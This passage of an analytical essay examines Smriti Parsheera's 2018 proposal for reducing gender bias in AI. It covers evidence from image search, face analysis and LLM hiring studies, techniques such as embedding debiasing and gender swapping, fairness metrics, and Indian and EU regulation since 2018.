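On image search, Parsheera cites *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), by Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson, but gives none of its figures. They compared the people in Google's image results for various occupations with American employment statistics. On average, the results slightly under-represented women and slightly exaggerated stereotypes, but some gaps were much bigger. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. The researchers also showed participants results with altered proportions of women, and found that the pictures accounted for about 7% of the participants' later estimates of how many women did a job.

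This effect on viewers is small, but it supports Parsheera's claim more directly than the cooking example does, because it links biased output to what people believe. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) later added support, concluding that the rise of images online makes gender bias significantly worse.

In her talk, but not in the paper, Parsheera also cited error rates of 20 to 34% for darker-skinned women in what her slides call "facial recognition tools". The figures come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph rather than identify the person. The error rates for lighter-skinned men were below 1%. This problem differs from the cooking example because the programs worked worse for one group without necessarily portraying it in a stereotyped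 way. Looking at gender alone would have hidden much of the problem, because the programs did far better on lighter-skinned women.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Gender bias learned from data has become a more pressing problem with chatbots, because people use the same model to translate, write and judge job applications. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose age as their test because it can be checked against facts. The US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men across occupations.

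The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. According to Nature Asia, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, and when ChatGPT rated the résumés, it scored older men higher than women. Stanford University (2025) adds that the women's résumés also showed less experience, even though the starting information was the same. The 1.6-year gap is modest, but it cannot accurately reflect the workforce, so it is better evidence of distortion than a study that only finds more male engineers than female ones.

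Other experiments on hiring have found the opposite preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a study by David Rozado of 22 language models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them. The models still recommended lower pay for the women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man.

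The preference for women isn't universal either. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India, asking them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The most balanced model, Llama 3.1, chose the woman 41% of the time. The advertisement's wording may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it assessed candidates.

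Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things and call them all "bias". Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 82% never gave a working definition of the word. Preferring a woman to an otherwise identical man for a job is also gender bias, since nothing about the job justifies it, but it differs from the traditional bias in favor of men.

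Parsheera claims that AI applications "can often end up strengthening and reinforcing" society's biases. The evidence on translation, age and images supports the claim that they can, but "often" is harder to defend for hiring, where a model may favour women when choosing whom to hire but favour men on salary. Training data alone can't easily explain a preference for women if those data carry the stereotypes that Parsheera describes. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained chatbots not to discriminate, but none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also used invented choices between candidates, so they don't show how many real applicants have gained or lost a job because of a model's preference.

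## The three-step proposal and what has been done since

Parsheera supports the usual remedies for the shortage of women in AI, such as mentoring, funding and larger university intakes, but only as a first step. In her paper, published in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope*, she doubts that "merely increasing the number of women" would make the way the field produces knowledge diverse enough.

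Her reason comes from the philosopher of science Sandra Harding, who thought it important to bring excluded groups into science but more important to ask whose agendas science pursues. In *Objectivity and Diversity*, Harding asks how a piece of research affects the most vulnerable people and whether they have a say in it. She does not reject objectivity, and in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, a lecture abstract, she argues that research that starts from the daily lives of vulnerable groups can be more reliable and make better predictions.

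Parsheera argues that private funders will leave the choice of problems to the market. The health of rural women in India, for example, may not interest many AI researchers, partly because they lack long-term funding and data. Her other example is algorithmic credit, in which software decides who gets a loan. She says only that it may work very differently in India than elsewhere. One possible reason is that a model trained on salaried borrowers with their own bank accounts could misjudge a woman who works on her family's land and is paid in kind.

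Parsheera therefore wants governments, businesses and the public to help set research agendas and to supply money, ethical frameworks and open data. India has since done some of this. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, a national platform holds more than 9,500 datasets, and researchers and firms can use over 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates. These totals do not show how much of this serves rural women.

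The number of women in a field and its research agenda may also be harder to separate than Harding's distinction implies. In the patent study by Koning and colleagues, all-female teams were more likely to work on women's health. Recruiting women might therefore change the agenda, at least where they can choose their own projects.

### Step one: public standards and fairness by design

Parsheera's first step is a set of global minimum standards for AI, which the public would help to develop and each region would apply in its own context. They would replace the internal ethics policies of technology companies. At their centre is fairness by design, which means building fairness into a system from its conception. She takes the idea from a 2018 article in Harvard Business Review by Ahmed Abbasi and three co-authors. According to McIntire, the University of Virginia business school where two of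 them taught, they adapted it from "privacy by design" while building a mobile platform for people at risk of heart disease. It has five components:

1. Put data scientists and social scientists on the same team.
2. Find and address the biases of data annotators.
3. Include fairness among the measures used to assess the program.
4. Collect enough training samples to meet those fairness measures.
5. Use debiasing techniques.

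Parsheera sees a problem with her own proposal, because she expects producers to interpret ethical guidelines flexibly and "under-produce" fairness unless enforcement is strict. AI systems are opaque and people disagree about what fairness requires, so a firm could easily defend whatever it had done. But she rejects heavy regulation and strict controls before release, because they could stifle innovation and many states lack the capacity to run them.

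Parsheera writes that fairness by design "should compel developers" to put fairness first, but a standard can't compel developers if nobody enforces it. Her second step, free tools, makes compliance cheaper, which would help a small firm that wants to be fair but doesn't know how. It wouldn't change the behaviour of a firm that sees no reason to comply. She doesn't consider intermediate measures, such as a government refusing to buy systems that fail a published test, which would take far less capacity than policing a whole market.

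### What governments and standards bodies did

India has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications, issued a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending the standard beyond tabular data. This would bring in the kinds of systems Parsheera wrote about, such as translation and image labelling.

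The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a government committee, conclude that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. They call for systems that are fair, unbiased and tested for discrimination, and prefer voluntary commitments, some of which may later become compulsory. They also cite limited regulatory capacity as a reason for ministries and regulators to work together. This approach is close to Parsheera's and has a similar weakness, as the Press Information Bureau acknowledges that the current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". It lists common standards on fairness as a medium-term task.

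In 2018, Parsheera criticized two Indian policy documents on AI for not addressing gender in education and research. The 2026 summary mentions women, but as frequent targets of deepfakes.

International bodies have since published the kind of technical detail that her paper lacks, though firms don't have to follow it. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) describes sources of unwanted bias, and a specification from ISO/IEC (2024) gives techniques for reducing it at each stage of a system's life. A standard from IEEE (2025) collects the widely used definitions of fairness, with a way to calculate each and procedures for testing.

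The European Union chose binding rules. Under its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures to correct it, as van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as lifts. The December 2027 date covers employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, so it will apply to software that shortlists job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies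 it.

The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick reports that the permission now extends to other AI systems and models, without any new duty to look for bias. The change matters less for gender alone, because European data protection law classes ethnicity, but not sex, as sensitive data. A firm may well need the permission to check whether its program fails darker-skinned women in particular, as the face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* did.

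The delay gives some support to Parsheera's doubts about regulation. Orrick attributes it partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards, and the EU has far more regulatory capacity than most of the countries she had in mind. In 2026 Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* still listed the European standard on bias as a draft, with public consultation expected in September. However, the EU will eventually be able to penalise a firm that ignores bias in its data, which is not possible under a voluntary standard.

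### Step two: tools that find and reduce bias

Parsheera wants governments and others to fund research on fairness tools and make the results freely available. She argues that the market will supply too few good tools because they benefit many people who never pay for them.

Her first example is the debiased word embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Their method takes the gender direction out of words that ought to be neutral. If *g* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *w* is the vector for such a word, the program replaces *w* with

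w′ = w − (w · g)g

and rescales the result to length 1. In the invented example from the previous section, the gender direction runs along the first number, so "nurse" changes from (5, 12) to (0, 12) before rescaling. Its cosine with "she" falls from 0.97 to 0.80 and its cosine with "he" rises from 0.51 to 0.80. The program leaves words such as "queen" alone, because they are about gender by definition.

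A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both. But equalising also removes useful distinctions, since English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that changes the embedding less.

The method removes what it was designed to remove, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender bias remains. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding and used a program to sort the debiased versions into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and used it to predict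 the original leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The reason is that debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly moves it relative to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this problem, which they called indirect bias. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and after debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". Their method therefore reduces indirect bias in some cases, but Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that most of it survives. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program that screens résumés could still learn to favour men from these associations, but they did not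 test this.

### Gender swapping

Another of Parsheera's examples changes the training data instead. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) describes a program for detecting abusive posts that classed "You are a good woman" as sexist, probably because "woman" appeared so often in the sexist tweets it had learned from. Park and colleagues added a copy of the training data with the genders swapped, so that "he" became "she" and "woman" became "man". A gendered word then appears as often in harmless posts as its counterpart does, so relying on it doesn't help the program classify posts.

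To measure the effect, they wrote 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender and compared the program's error rates for men and women. Debiased embeddings alone barely changed the gap, and widened it in one type of program. Gender swapping narrowed it greatly. The best combination used both and reduced the two measures of the gap by 98% and 89%, while the score on ordinary test data fell only from 0.887 to 0.873.

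That result looks less impressive given that the same program scored 0.667 at telling abuse from harmless text on the paired sentences, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It had become almost equally bad at judging sentences about men and about women. When Park and colleagues added a first round of training on a larger, less biased set of tweets, the best score on the paired sentences rose to 0.912, with a somewhat bigger loss on the ordinary test. Better data improved accuracy more than either correction did, which fits what Cowgill and colleagues found with their 400 engineers.

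### Two kinds of fairness, and a test that misses bias

Parsheera's example of a widely available tool is Google's What-If, a free program that lets users examine a model by different standards of fairness, two of which she mentions. A "group unaware" model applies one rule to everybody and ignores gender. Under "demographic parity", the same share of each group succeeds.

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job, and a program scores them out of 100. The employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 70, which gives 30 men and 10 women. To reach demographic parity with the same 40 places, the employer would raise the pass mark for men and lower it for women, so that the top 40% of each group is shortlisted.

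| Rule | Men shortlisted (of 60) | Women shortlisted (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Group unaware: one pass mark | 30 (50%) | 10 (25%) |
| Demographic parity: top 40% of each group | 24 (40%) | 16 (40%) |

Switching from the single pass mark to parity gives six men's places to women. If the scores measure ability well, those men would have done the job better than the women who replace them. If the scores underrate women, however, the single pass mark rejects women who deserved a place. The tool can display both results, but somebody still has to decide which case applies, so better software does not remove the disagreement about fairness that worried Parsheera in step one.

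Parsheera also recommends stress tests, in which a tester randomly changes the gender of some candidates and checks whether the number of women on the shortlist changes. This catches a program that uses gender directly but can miss one that uses a proxy, which is information that tends to go with gender.

Suppose that the program in the example doesn't use gender but deducts ten points for a career break, and that more of the women have had one. The tester swaps the gender labels, every score stays the same, and the program passes. Without the deduction, 52% of the men (31) and 48% of the women (19) might have reached 70 points, so nearly all of the gap came from a rule that the test could not detect. A better test would also change the career break, but the tester would first have to suspect that the break affects scores, and then decide whether it is relevant to how well someone will do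 the job.

Chatbots make both problems harder. A word embedding has one fixed list of numbers for each word, which a developer can edit, but a large language model calculates new numbers from the surrounding text each time. Correcting bias on one measure can also leave it in place on another. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* favoured women in hiring but not in pay, so a developer who checked only the hiring decisions would have found no disadvantage for women. The models in *Who Gets the Callback?* tended to favour men, so a correction designed for one model could make another more biased.

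### Step three: changing the source data

Parsheera regards debiasing tools as a short-term remedy. People outside AI produce the text that machines learn from, so she wants writers, journalists, publishers and policymakers to use gender-fair language. This can mean feminisation, which names women explicitly ("he or she"), or neutralisation, which avoids gendered forms ("chairperson"). The state would encourage gender-fair language through education and, if necessary, other policies.

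Her source is a review by Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* They found consistent evidence, across several languages and methods, that people who read a masculine form meant to include everyone think mostly of men. This can affect decisions. In an Austrian study, people judged men a better fit than women for a chief executive's job when the advertisement used only the masculine title, but judged them equally suited when it used both the masculine and feminine titles. When researchers asked Germans to suggest candidates for chancellor, fewer named a woman if the question used only the masculine word.

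Feminisation can also disadvantage women. Italians found a woman less persuasive when she was introduced as *professoressa* than as *professore*. *Language, Cognition, and Gender*, an editorial on related research, describes an experiment in which naming both sexes made women more visible in an occupation. It also lowered people's estimates of pay, but only for occupations where women predominate.

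Sczesny and colleagues conclude that people use gender-fair language more when official rules support it. Austria fines employers whose advertisements fail to address both sexes, and 9% of its job advertisements used masculine forms for everyone, compared with 27% in German-speaking Switzerland. This fits poorly with Parsheera's preference for avoiding strict rules in AI. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, however, and Sczesny and colleagues call for more research on everyday speech and writing.

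The larger problem is that all these studies concern human readers. Parsheera infers that the same changes would make language software fairer. This is plausible for feminisation, since a model trained on text that often places "she" near "engineer" should link the two more closely. Neutralisation is less certain to help, because a word like "chairperson" gives a model no evidence that women chair meetings. Turkish and Finnish pronouns are already neutral, and Google Translate still translated them using gender stereotypes.

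Another objection is that new writing is a small part of models' training data. Decades of books, news and web pages will remain in it however journalists write next year. This is a good reason not to expect quick results, but developers can give more weight to recent writing or add gender-swapped copies of old text. They also finish training chatbots on a much smaller set of examples that people have written or selected, where careful wording should have more effect.

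Parsheera's proposal does not require rewriting historical records or employment statistics, so it largely avoids another objection some would raise, that data should describe the world as it is. On this view, if most engineers are men, a model that has learned otherwise is wrong. But "police officer" is as accurate as "policeman", and more accurate when the officer is a woman. Existing data also doesn't always match the world. Google's image results for "CEO" showed a smaller share of women than actually held the job, so correcting them would have made them more accurate. And a translator cannot tell from even a correct statistic about engineers whether a particular engineer is a man.

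### How others have received the paper

The paper seems to have attracted little detailed discussion. A 2022 review of gender bias in AI by Nadeem and colleagues cites it only in a list of works that raise the concern and does not assess the three steps.

Much of what Parsheera proposed has since happened in some form, but the evidence that she influenced it is limited. She presented the paper at a telecommunications conference, and five years later India's telecommunications engineers published a fairness standard. They could have developed it without reading her paper, because the idea of fairness by design came from Abbasi and his co-authors and, by her own account, an Indian government task force had already called for audits of AI for human bias.
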